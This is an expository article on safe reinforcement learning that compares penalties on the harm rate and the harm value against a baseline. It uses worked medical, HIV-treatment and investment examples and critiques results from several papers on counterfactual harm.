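# Penalising how likely harm is or how large it is in safe reinforcement learning

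## What it means for an action to be worse than a baseline

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions from the results of earlier ones. At each step the agent is in a state, which is what it can observe about the situation, such as a patient's test results. It takes an action, receives a numerical outcome (higher is better) and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the outcomes over time, usually with later outcomes counting for less. Where trial and error would put people at risk, as in medicine, the agent often has to learn from offline data, which are records of past states, actions and outcomes, and cannot try anything new.

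Safe reinforcement learning aims for more than a high expected return. One approach compares the agent's choice with a baseline, which is a reference action or policy such as the current standard of care. An agent can beat the baseline on average and still leave many people worse off than the baseline would have. To discourage this, a designer can penalise the agent for the probability that its action turns out worse than the baseline, or for the expected amount by which it turns out worse. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define these as the harm rate and the harm value, respectively, in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

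### Potential outcomes and the shortfall

We can't directly observe whether an action was worse than the baseline. If a patient has surgery, we see the outcome of surgery but not what would have happened to the same patient on medication. Statisticians therefore define a potential outcome for each possible action in each case, such as Y(surgery) and Y(medication). We observe only the potential outcome for the action taken.

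Averages do not determine the joint distribution of potential outcomes, which is how the outcomes go together within the same case. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, recount a much-debated example from Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment cuts the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. The treatment kills none of the women, but it saves 49% of the men and kills another 21% who would have lived without it. A rule based only on average benefit treats the two groups identically. Kallus (2022) notes in *What's the Harm?* that even an average effect of zero can conceal a sizeable group whom the change hurts.

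Suppose, for the sake of definition, that both potential outcomes are known. The shortfall of an action in one case is then

L = max(0, Y(baseline) − Y(action)).

The shortfall L is zero when the action does at least as well as the baseline, and otherwise it is the amount lost relative to the baseline. The harm rate is P(L > 0), the probability of any shortfall. The harm value is E[L], the average shortfall over all cases, counting unharmed cases as zero. Dividing the harm value by the harm rate gives the mean harm when harmed, which is the average loss among cases with a shortfall. Li and colleagues define both the harm rate and the harm value separately for each state, so each describes the cases that share that state.

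Five invented patients are enough to see the definitions at work.

| Patient | Outcome, baseline | Outcome, action A | Outcome, action B | Shortfall, A | Shortfall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Both actions raise the average outcome from 6 to 7. Action A harms patients 3 and 4, so its harm rate is 0.4, its harm value is 0.6 and its mean harm when harmed is 1.5. Action B harms only patient 5, but more severely, with a harm rate of 0.2, a harm value of 1.2 and a mean harm when harmed of 6. A is therefore twice as harmful as B by harm rate, but half as harmful by harm value.

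Harm value and harm rate can disagree only when the outcome has more than two levels. If the outcome is binary, such as died (0) or survived (1), every harmed case loses exactly 1, so the two measures are equal, as Scauda and colleagues note. Much of the statistical work on harm assumes binary outcomes, and *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) does so throughout. Results from this work apply to both measures and give no reason to prefer one of them.

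### Charging for harm and capping it

A designer can build either measure into the agent's goal in two ways. The first is a penalty, where the agent maximises the outcome minus β times the harm, and β is the penalty weight. With β = 1, penalising the harm rate in the table gives A a score of 7 − 0.4 = 6.6 and B a score of 7 − 0.2 = 6.8, so the agent picks B. Penalising the harm value gives A 7 − 0.6 = 6.4 and B 7 − 1.2 = 5.8, so the agent picks A. B now scores below the baseline, which scores 6 because its harm relative to itself is zero.

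The example uses β = 1 for both penalties for convenience, but the two weights have different units. The harm rate is a fraction, so its β deducts a fixed number of outcome points for each harmed case, however small the harm. The harm value is already in outcome points, so its β multiplies each point lost.

A constraint, by contrast, sets a limit on the harm and lets the agent maximise the expected outcome within it. A cap of 0.25 on the harm rate allows B but not A, while a cap of 1 on the harm value allows A but not B.

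Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four patients who each face a choice between surgery and medication at two successive steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, with an average harm rate of 1/2 relative to medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and an average harm rate of 1/4. A designer who caps the average harm rate at 1/4 gets the second policy. Ignoring discounting, a designer who penalises the harm rate with weight β also gets it once β exceeds 0.5, because the second policy lowers each patient's outcome by 0.25 on average and the harm rate summed over the two steps by 0.5.

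Li and colleagues show that for any given β, some cap on harm leads to the same policy. But the designer chooses something different in each case. With a penalty, the designer chooses how much weight harm gets relative to the average outcome, without fixing the amount of harm, while a constraint limits that amount directly, even if this lowers the average outcome. If a new version of a treatment brings larger gains, an agent under a penalty may accept more harm to get them, while an agent under a cap must stay within the limit.

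Jin and Egami set a cap, α, on the probability that a new individual ends up worse off than under no treatment. The expected number harmed among m new individuals is then at most mα, or 50 people in 1,000 when α is 5%. They also point out that treating people at random with probability α would satisfy this cap whatever the treatment does, so a cap is useful only alongside a goal worth pursuing. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026), a statistical paper on tracing harm to its causal pathways, treats the choice of cap as normative and dependent on the application, and the same holds for β.

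### Three readings of "the probability of being worse"

The claim that a treatment has "a 10% probability of being worse than the baseline" could mean any of three things. A surgeon may mean that this particular patient has a one-in-ten chance of a worse result, because the outcome depends partly on luck. A health ministry may mean that the treatment hurts one patient in ten, and would hurt the same patients again if it were repeated. A statistician may mean that, given the data, there is a 10% probability that the treatment's average result is below the baseline's.

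Under both the surgeon's claim and the ministry's, a patient drawn at random from those in a given state has a 10% probability of a shortfall, so the harm rate is the same. But people judge the two situations differently. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of harm. The expected number of people harmed is one in both, but many people find it more troubling to concentrate all the risk on a single victim. Averaging the harm rate or the harm value over the whole population hides that difference.

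The statistician's claim is about the average effect. Jin and Egami imagine an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same magnitude. With enough data, one could be practically certain that the intervention improves the average, but the harm rate would still be 40%. Jin and Egami therefore treat methods that keep a policy's average from falling below the status quo as separate from their own work.

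From here on, the harm rate means the share of cases, within a state or a population, that the action leaves worse off than the baseline would have. Li and colleagues define it the same way, taking the probability over the population of individuals.

### Choosing the baseline

Scauda and colleagues describe harm as inherently relative, so a designer has to choose a reference policy before measuring it. That choice can reverse the conclusion about harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines expected harm as the harm value with the user's utility as the outcome. The paper gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% under both treatments.

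| Option | Survival | Harm rate against no treatment | Harm rate against treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 16% |

Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients whom it kills and who would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues argue that this explains why doctors favour treatment 1 even though the survival rates are equal. If treatment 1 is the standard of care and therefore the baseline, doing nothing becomes the most harmful option, because 30% of patients die who would have lived under standard care. Treatment 2 harms 16% against this baseline, assuming that a patient's reaction to it is independent of how the patient would otherwise fare.

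Beckers and colleagues find "no treatment" a highly problematic default because a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody, and doing nothing would rank above treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that they never claim the default action is harmless or morally preferable. It is a point of comparison, and any action is trivially no worse than itself. Beckers and colleagues' objection is sound against an agent that only minimises harm, but weaker when harm is a penalty on the outcome. With survival as the outcome, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1β against 0.5 for doing nothing, so the agent withholds treatment only if β is above 3. Treatment 1, where available, beats both.

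Richens and colleagues start from a default action, whereas Beckers and colleagues start from a default utility, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect, and also compare what was done with every available alternative. Taking a cure as the default, Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die under it and would have survived under treatment 2. Richens and colleagues object that medicine ordinarily measures a drug's harm against a placebo or control group, and does not call a drug harmful because another would have suited some patients better. Their convention seems natural for asking what a drug does to people who would otherwise go without it, though a patient denied a better drug that was available might disagree.

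The default affects amounts of harm as well as counts. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery restores full health (utility 1) but carries a probability p of death (utility 0). If p is 10% and the default is full health, medication has an expected harm of 0.5 and surgery 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If the default is instead 0.5, because the patient has long been used to life on medication, medication has an expected harm of zero and surgery 0.05.

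### Harm and failing to benefit

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a restaurant customer who considers leaving a tip but decides not to. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, it is natural to think that the customer has harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the waiter has merely missed a benefit. The action and its effect are the same in both places, but the default differs. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern consider it a strength of their definition that it traces the disagreement about harm to the choice of default. They offer no general rule for choosing a default, since reasonable people can disagree about it.

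Their later paper gives figures for the example. The bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and each dollar of tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter. If a customer has $30 to spare, any tip of $20 or more causes zero harm, even though leaving all $30 would benefit the waiter most. If a customer has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.04, because the best available tip was $4 higher. With a $20 tip as the baseline, the shortfall L would include the whole missing $19, whereas their measure includes only the $4 that the customer could have added.

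Richens and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. In one version, a doctor fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require. In the other, a passing bystander with no duty of care does nothing. The patient dies in both. The doctor's baseline is giving the required treatment, so the omission counts as harm. The bystander's baseline is doing nothing, so the inaction is a failure to benefit the patient, not harm in this sense, though it may still be reprehensible.

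Harm measures only losses below the baseline. An agent that copies the baseline in every state therefore has a harm rate and a harm value of zero, even if a much better action was available. The incentive to find that action must come from the outcome term in the agent's objective.

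## Penalising how often an action is worse

The harm rate counts a loss of one point the same as a loss of fifty. There are serious arguments for this, although it looks like a defect.

### The case for counting people

Suppose a new treatment leaves one patient in ten worse off than the standard treatment would have. Each of those patients can object that the change was bad for them, and larger gains for other people do not answer that. The harm rate gives every such patient the same weight. *What's the Harm?* presents this as fairness to individuals, in contrast to average welfare. Its main example is a website where half the users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The new design may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have made half the users start clicking and the other half stop. If each user's responses to the two designs are like independent coin flips,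 a quarter of users are worse off, though the average is unchanged.

The Hippocratic principle of "do no harm" seems to require the same thing, since a doctor who follows it does not treat one patient's recovery as making up for another's injury. Li and colleagues appeal to this principle, as do Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025) in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*.

Counting also avoids disputes about the size of a harm, because we only need to rank two outcomes to say that someone is worse off. Li and colleagues describe a school administrator who must choose between expulsion, detention and tutoring for a disruptive pupil. People might agree that expulsion left the pupil worse off than tutoring would have, but disagree about how much worse. The choice of scale doesn't matter either. HIV researchers can record the amount of virus in the blood as a count or as the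 logarithm of that count. Taking logarithms preserves the order, so the harm rate stays the same, although the harm value generally changes.

### Where the case is weaker

Giving every loss equal weight is attractive when the losses are similar, but much less so when they differ, because a day of nausea counts as much as a death. The problem is worse when outcomes are measured on a fine scale, since almost any two treatments then give slightly different results. Suppose two brands of the same blood pressure pill differ by a fraction of a unit in each patient, and each brand is better for half of patients. Switching brands then has a harm rate of 50%. A drug that cures 90% of patients and kills the other 10%, who would otherwise have lived, has a harm rate of only 10%. Kallus's general definition in *What's the Harm?* allows a threshold, so a designer could count only losses above, for example,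 five points. This removes the trivial cases, but someone then has to measure the size of losses after all.

The appeal to medical ethics is also open to challenge. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm, which the harm rate counts, occurs when a patient does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when patients with the same known features have a worse expected outcome with the treatment than without it. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics in practice holds doctors to a "due standard of care", which often rests on trials that compare averages. If a trial finds two treatments equally good on average, a doctor may prescribe either one without breaching any duty, even though this causes counterfactual harm to the patients who would have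 done better on the other.

Sarvet and Stensrud also question the asymmetry between acting and not acting. Withholding a treatment from a patient it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient it would save. A penalty on harm gives the first decision more weight.

These arguments show that "do no harm" does not by itself commit anyone to using the harm rate, but counting harmed people could still be right. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that supporters and opponents of counterfactual harm will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The dispute matters most for treatments that help most of a group and hurt the rest.

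Calculating the harm rate requires only a ranking of outcomes, but the agent's full objective also includes the average outcome, which depends on the scale. For example, switching from a count to its logarithm can change which treatment has the higher average. The penalty weight β also depends on the scale because it is measured in outcome points. Capping the harm rate instead of penalising it removes β, but the agent still maximises an average. Using the harm rate therefore keeps a disputed scale from distorting the harm term, but not the outcome term.

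### Building the harm rate into a learning agent

Li and colleagues' four-patient example shows the kind of choice the penalty is meant to change. The two policies, surgery twice and surgery followed by medication, differ only at the second step, where surgery gives the four patients a total of 12 and medication gives 11. Surgery leaves two of the four worse off at that step than medication would. An agent that maximises the average would still choose surgery, because its average is a quarter of a point higher.

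To discourage such choices, Li and colleagues replace the outcome at each step t with a utility:

R(a) = Y(a) − β × HR(x; a, a′).

Here x is the patient's current state, a is the action, a′ is the baseline action and HR is the harm rate among patients in that state.

The algorithm trains the agent on offline data in two stages. In the first, it estimates the harm rate and adjusts the recorded outcomes. It fits one regression to predict the average outcome of each action from the state, and another to predict how widely outcomes vary around that average. It then uses a formula to calculate the harm rate from these estimates and ρ, the correlation between the two potential outcomes. The value of ρ has to be assumed because it cannot be estimated from the data. Finally, the algorithm subtracts β times the harm rate from each recorded outcome.

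For example, suppose surgery has an estimated harm rate of 0.3 in some state, and β is 5. A patient in that state who had surgery and scored 7 has an adjusted score of 5.5. A patient who had medication, the baseline, and scored 6 keeps the 6, because the baseline carries no penalty. Every surgical patient in that state gets the same deduction, including those who did very well, because nobody can tell from the records which of them surgery harmed.

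In the second stage, the agent runs fitted Q-iteration, a standard method of learning from offline data. The method estimates a function Q(x, a), which is the expected total of adjusted outcomes if the agent takes action a in state x and chooses the best actions afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later outcomes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary Q, such as zero for every state and action.
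2. For each record, add the adjusted outcome to γ times the highest current Q in the next state.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these sums from the state and action, and use it as the new Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

When Q starts at zero, the first round includes only immediate outcomes, and each later round includes one more step. The agent can therefore accept a worse result now if it leads to a state with better prospects. Since the penalty is already in the data, a designer could replace fitted Q-iteration with another offline learning algorithm without redesigning that algorithm.

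### What the theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible policy on the penalised objective. With high probability, the regret is at most the sum of three terms:

- **Error in the harm rate:** 4ε√d / [λ(1 − γ)²], where ε reflects the largest error in the estimated harm rates.
- **Error in fitting Q:** 2CdMκ log(n) / [λ(1 − γ)³√n], where n is the number of records.
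- **Error from the starting guess:** 2γᴷ(M + β) / (1 − γ)², where K is the number of rounds.

In these formulas, d is the number of features that describe a state and action, λ measures how well the records cover those features, M is the largest possible size of an outcome, and C and κ are constants. The first term shrinks only if the harm estimates improve, the middle one shrinks as the data grow, and the last shrinks quickly as the agent runs more rounds. With γ = 0.9, the value in Li and colleagues' experiments, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies any error in the harm rate by 100.

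The first term should also include a factor of β, which the printed bound omits. The algorithm multiplies the estimated harm rate by β before subtracting it, so when β is 7, an error of 0.02 in that rate becomes an error of 0.14 in the adjusted outcome. The theorem also assumes that Q is a linear function of the features, but the experiments use a small neural network, so the bound is at best a guide to them.

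A second theorem bounds the difference between the learned policy's harm and that of the best policy under the chosen β, but it does not limit the harm itself. If the best penalised policy harms 30% of patients at each step, the theorem guarantees only that the learned policy will harm close to 30% given enough data. A designer who needs harm below 5% has to find a suitable β or impose a cap.

The bound on the difference in harm also depends on how often the agent faces near-ties, where the best action is barely better than the next best. Regret can then be small even if the agent makes many wrong choices, each only slightly worse on the penalised objective but possibly much more harmful. Li and colleagues assume that the probability of a gap smaller than t between the best and next-best actions is at most a constant times t to the power α. When α is 1, the harm bound shrinks with the square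 root of the regret bound, so reducing the regret bound a hundredfold reduces the harm bound only tenfold.

### Results on HIV treatment

Li and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over 60 months. They sorted the base drug combinations into two groups and the complementary drugs into two more, which gave four possible treatments, and used one as the baseline.

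An agent that ignored harm achieved an average outcome of 6.063 with a harm rate of 0.268. With β = 5 and ρ = 0, the penalised agent had a lower harm rate, 0.081, but also a lower average outcome, 5.112. The table gives the penalised agent's results for every setting. Its last two columns show the outcome minus β times the harm rate for the penalised agent and for the agent that ignored harm.

| ρ | β | Outcome | Harm rate | Reduction in harm rate | Penalised score | Score of agent ignoring harm |
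|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 | 54% | 4.96 | 5.26 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 | 70% | 4.71 | 4.72 |
| 0 | 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 | 76% | 4.64 | 4.19 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.317 | 0.126 | 53% | 4.94 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.085 | 0.109 | 59% | 4.54 | 4.72 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4.901 | 0.065 | 76% | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.701 | 0.130 | 51% | 5.31 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.246 | 0.113 | 58% | 4.68 | 4.72 |
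| 1 | 7 | 5.066 | 0.077 | 71% | 4.53 | 4.19 |

Li and colleagues report that harm falls by "approximately 70%" when β exceeds 3. That is a fair summary of the six rows with β at 5 or 7, where the reduction averages 68%, though it ranges from 58% to 76%. They also describe the outcome as comparable to that of the agent that ignored harm, but in those six rows it is 13% to 19% lower, which seems a substantial loss.

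The penalised agent did much better than the historical prescriptions in the data, which had an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383. The agent that ignored harm also beat those prescriptions on both measures, so much of the improvement over past practice came from learning to choose better treatments and did not require the penalty.

In five of the nine rows, the last two columns show that the penalised agent scores lower on outcome minus β times harm than the agent that ignored harm. With β = 3 and ρ = 0, it lost 0.739 outcome points while reducing the harm rate by 0.146. That is about 5 points per unit of harm rate, although the designer had set the penalty at 3. The results are therefore weak evidence that the agent found the best trade-off for each β. They don't prove that the algorithm failed, because the reported figures weight all months equally, whereas the agent discounts later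 ones, and the table gives no margins of error.

A more basic limitation is that Li and colleagues score the learned policy with the same kind of harm estimates they used to train it, because the other potential outcomes are missing. If a treatment is wrongly estimated to be harmless, the agent will favour it and the evaluation will also count it as harmless. In addition, the harm rate of the agent that ignored harm is 0.268 at every value of ρ, although estimated harm rates should generally change with ρ. Some of the percentage reductions may therefore compare figures that rest on different assumptions.

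The simulations avoid the first problem because they generate both potential outcomes. In a non-linear simulation with 1,000 individuals, the harm-aware agent reduced average harm from 0.096 to 0.036, while the discounted outcome fell from 3.780 to 3.393. But average harm measures the size of the losses, not how many people suffered them. The paper's main method penalises the harm rate, and neither experiment directly measures how much the true harm rate fell.

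### The best rule for a single decision

With one decision and a binary outcome, the effect of a harm-rate penalty is easy to state exactly. Let the benefit rate be the share of people whom a treatment saves and the harm rate the share whom it kills. The average effect is the benefit rate minus the harm rate. An agent with penalty weight β treats a group only if

benefit rate − harm rate − β × harm rate > 0,

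or equivalently if the benefit rate is more than (1 + β) times the harm rate.

Wu and colleagues prove that the best rule under a cap on the harm rate has the same form. β takes the value at which the rule's overall harm rate equals the cap, so a tighter cap means a larger β. If the rule that treats every group with a positive average effect already meets the cap, β is zero and that rule is still the best.

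Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups of patients. In one, a drug benefits 80% and harms 20%. In the other, it benefits 60% and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.6 in both, so a rule based on averages recommends the drug for both groups. A rule with a harm penalty always recommends it for the second group, but recommends it for the first only if β is below 3, because the average effect in that group is three times the harm rate.

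Excluding the first group spares 200 of every 1,000 people in it from harm but denies 800 a benefit. If the outcome is survival, 600 more people die than if everyone had received the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud argue more generally that when the outcome is death, policies that optimise for counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. A supporter could reply that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, so the deaths shouldn't count equally. Sarvet and Stensrud respond that patients can almost never learn whether a treatment harmed or saved them, so a policymaker would be accepting additional, observable deaths to prevent harms that nobody can verify. This objection seems strong when β is large. At β = 0.5, though, the rule would withhold a treatment only when it harmed at least two people for every three it helped.

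Wu and colleagues also cite Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, it reduced deaths within 28 days from 31% to 25%, but a separate analysis linked it to more cases of serious bleeding. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. Wu and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to growing evidence of adverse effects, but the title of the official notice they cite says the drug failed to show a survival benefit. If that was the reason, the drug's average effect was enough to count against it. Bleeding and survival are also different outcomes, whereas the harm rate compares the same outcome under two actions.

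Their main application uses records of 5,735 patients in intensive care, of whom 2,184 received right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to monitor it. The outcome is survival beyond 30 days. A rule based on average effects would give the procedure to 75% of patients, about twice the share who received it. The doctors' own decisions had an estimated harm rate of between 5.5% and 7.9%, depending on how a patient's outcomes with and without the procedure are assumed to be related.

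The most cautious version of Wu and colleagues' method assumes the highest harm rate that the data allow. With a cap of 5%, it treats roughly the same share of patients as the doctors did but chooses different ones, which raises estimated survival and lowers estimated harm. Under less cautious versions, estimated survival is not significantly lower than under the average-based rule. With a cap of 2%, the most cautious version must withhold the procedure from many more patients. These estimates come from models fitted to the same records and assume that the records include every important difference between treated and untreated patients, so they are not a substitute for a trial.

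All of these results concern outcomes in which a person either survives or dies. Wu and colleagues say that an extension to graded outcomes would have to account for the amount of harm as well as the harm rate.

### When each winner becomes the next baseline

A designer might improve a policy repeatedly, adopting each better version as the baseline for the next. Counting can go wrong here if the designer considers only whether a new action is more likely to be better than worse. Suppose three treatments behave like a set of "non-transitive" dice, each with three equally likely outcomes, and a patient's results under different treatments are independent.

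| Treatment | Possible outcomes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Any two of the treatments have nine equally likely pairs of outcomes. A gives a better result than B in five of the nine pairs, and the same is true of B compared with C and of C compared with A. A designer who starts with A and always adopts the treatment that is more likely to be better would switch to C, then to B, then back to A, and could continue indefinitely. Each switch has a harm rate of 4/9.

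Going round this circle can even leave the patient certain to be worse off. Suppose each switch permanently lowers every later outcome by 0.1. The outcomes in the table are all at least 1 apart, so the reduction does not change which treatment is preferred in any comparison. After three switches, all approved by the designer, the patient is back on A with an outcome 0.3 lower in every case.

The penalised objective rules this out. Let b be the current baseline. Its harm rate against itself is zero, so the agent prefers a new action a only if

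E[Y(a)] − β × HR(a; b) > E[Y(b)].

Rearranging gives

E[Y(a)] − E[Y(b)] > β × HR(a; b) ≥ 0.

Every accepted change must therefore raise the mean outcome. A sequence of such changes can never return to its starting point, because the mean rises with each one. The same holds for any penalty that is never negative and is zero for the baseline, including the harm value. It also holds for a cap on harm if the agent maximises the mean and changes only for a strict improvement, because keeping the baseline always satisfies the cap. If the means are estimated, however, errors could still lead the agent to accept a change that lowers the true mean.

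Li and colleagues propose a version of their method that measures harm against a baseline policy. This version can produce a policy with a better average outcome and limited harm relative to the baseline. They say it can produce a policy safer than the baseline, but this is impossible by their own measure, because the baseline's harm rate is already zero.

Harm can also build up over several changes while the mean keeps rising. Suppose ten patients all start with an outcome of 10. Each change takes 10 points from a different patient and gives 2 points to each of the other nine. The mean rises by 0.8 and the harm rate is 10%, so an agent with β = 5 accepts the change. After three such changes the mean is 12.4, but three patients have an outcome of 4. A 10% cap on the harm rate would allow each change if each new policy became the baseline for the next, but it would forbid going directly from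 the first policy to the last, because that harms three of the ten patients. To limit harm relative to the original policy, a designer has to keep that policy as the baseline throughout.

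## Penalising how much worse an action is

A penalty on the harm value grows with the size of each loss, so an agent is penalised more for a death than for a day of nausea. In some problems this leads to the same decisions as a penalty on the harm rate, and in others it leads to opposite ones.

### How the two measures are related

Every case either has a shortfall L below the baseline or has none, so the average shortfall is

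E[L] = P(L > 0) × E[L | L > 0] + P(L = 0) × 0.

The last term is zero, which leaves

harm value = harm rate × mean harm when harmed.

If the mean harm when harmed is the same number, m, for every action in every state, the harm value is m times the harm rate, so the two measures rank actions alike. The penalised agents also make the same choices if the weight on the harm rate is m times the weight on the harm value. The mean harm when harmed is constant if outcomes are only good or bad. For example, if survival scores 10 and death scores 0, every harmed patient loses 10, and a weight of 2 on the harm value has the same effect as a weight of 20 on the harm rate.

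If m were 2 in one state and 10 in another, the measures would still rank the actions within each state in the same order. But no single weight on the harm rate could reproduce the harm-value penalty in both states.

When m differs between actions, the two measures can rank the actions differently. They did so for the five patients in the earlier table because action B harmed half as many patients as action A, but the mean harm to those it harmed was four times as large.

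### Gains, losses and harm aversion

Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm, max(0, Y(action) − Y(baseline)). In any single case, at most one of benefit and harm is above zero, so benefit minus harm is simply the difference between the two outcomes. Averaging over all cases gives their theorem:

E[Y(action)] − E[Y(baseline)] = expected benefit − expected harm,

where the expected harm is the harm value. An agent that maximises the average outcome is therefore willing to cause more harm for an equal increase in benefit. Subtracting β times the harm value changes its objective to

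E[Y(baseline)] + expected benefit − (1 + β) × expected harm.

Each point lost now counts as much as 1 + β points gained. Richens and colleagues write β as λ and call it the agent's harm aversion.

In the five-patient table, action A has an expected benefit of 1.6 and an expected harm of 0.6. The figures for action B are 2.2 and 1.2. Both actions raise the average by 1 point, but the agent prefers A to the baseline whenever β is below about 1.67, and prefers B to it only when β is below about 0.83.

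The two treatments with equal survival rates are the simplest example of harm aversion. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%, but treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. By the theorem, treatment 2's expected benefit must also be 0.1 higher than treatment 1's.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit over no treatment | 0.3 | 0.4 |
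| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Outcome minus β × harm | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1β |

An agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either treatment, but any positive β makes it choose treatment 1. The harm figure of 0.1 depends on Richens and colleagues' assumption that the allergy which makes treatment 2 fatal is independent of whether a patient would survive untreated. If every allergic patient would have died untreated, treatment 2 would have the same survival rate but cause no harm.

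### How harm aversion differs from risk aversion

A harm-averse agent avoids only the losses its own action causes relative to the baseline, whereas a risk-averse agent avoids variable outcomes, whatever makes them vary.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the stock market. Her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply her investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The baseline is to leave the investment alone.

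An assistant that maximises the expected return sets K at 20. This raises the mean to $2,000, but if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a weight w times the variance of the return from each action's score. It multiplies the investment when w is small and cancels once w exceeds 0.003125. It never makes the trade, although the trade always leaves Alice better off. At w = 0.0031, for example, the best multiple scores 80.6, cancelling scores 80 and the trade scores 79. The trade loses because the variance penalty counts Alice's exposure to ordinary market fluctuations against it.

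A harm-averse assistant subtracts β times the harm value. The trade has no penalty because it always leaves Alice $10 better off than the baseline. Multiplying the investment by K leaves her worse off only when the return is negative, which has a 16% probability, and the expected harm is $8.33 × (K − 1). The assistant chooses K = 20 when β is below about 11.9 and makes the trade when β is higher.

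It never cancels, even though cancelling removes all the risk. Alice misses out whenever her return would have been above $80, so cancelling has an expected harm of about $51. (The formula in the paper's appendix gives about $31, apparently because of a sign error, but the assistant's choices are the same either way.)

A harm-averse assistant can therefore still take large risks. With β = 9, each dollar lost counts as much as ten gained, yet the assistant multiplies the investment by 20 because the possible gains outweigh the penalty. In doing so, it takes a one-in-six chance of making Alice's losses 20 times as large. If Alice also dislikes risk itself, the designer has to include that in the outcome.

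The two harm measures also differ in this example. The harm rate is 16% for every K above 1, because Alice loses out in the same cases, but the expected harm is about 8 cents when K is 1.01 and $158 when K is 20. A harm-rate penalty would therefore give the assistant no reason to choose a smaller K over a larger one once K is above 1.

Richens and colleagues generalise the argument beyond variance. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. An agent that maximises utility minus β times harm, with β positive, never chooses such an action. They claim that any "factual" objective, one that depends only on outcomes that actually occur, will favour a strictly harmful action after some change in the environment. Their proof changes the joint distribution of the potential outcomes while keeping each action's outcome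 distribution the same. This can reverse which of two actions is more harmful, but both actions' scores under a factual objective stay the same.

As worded, this theorem has an exception. An objective that rewards the agent only for taking the baseline action is factual, but that action has zero harm in every environment, so it is never strictly harmful. The theorem is better read as a warning about agents that sometimes depart from the baseline. The proof also shows that harm-averse agents cannot tell from outcome data alone which of the two environments they are in, so they need some further assumption.

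### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues also apply the harm-value penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much each daily dose reduces symptom severity. The baseline is a dose of zero.

The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. A penalty with β = 100 lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. A dose slightly below 19.3 mg halves the expected harm and reduces the average improvement by only 0.2%. A lower dose removes 90% of the harm and reduces the improvement by 2%. Richens and colleagues conclude that choosing doses by average effect leads to unnecessary harm.

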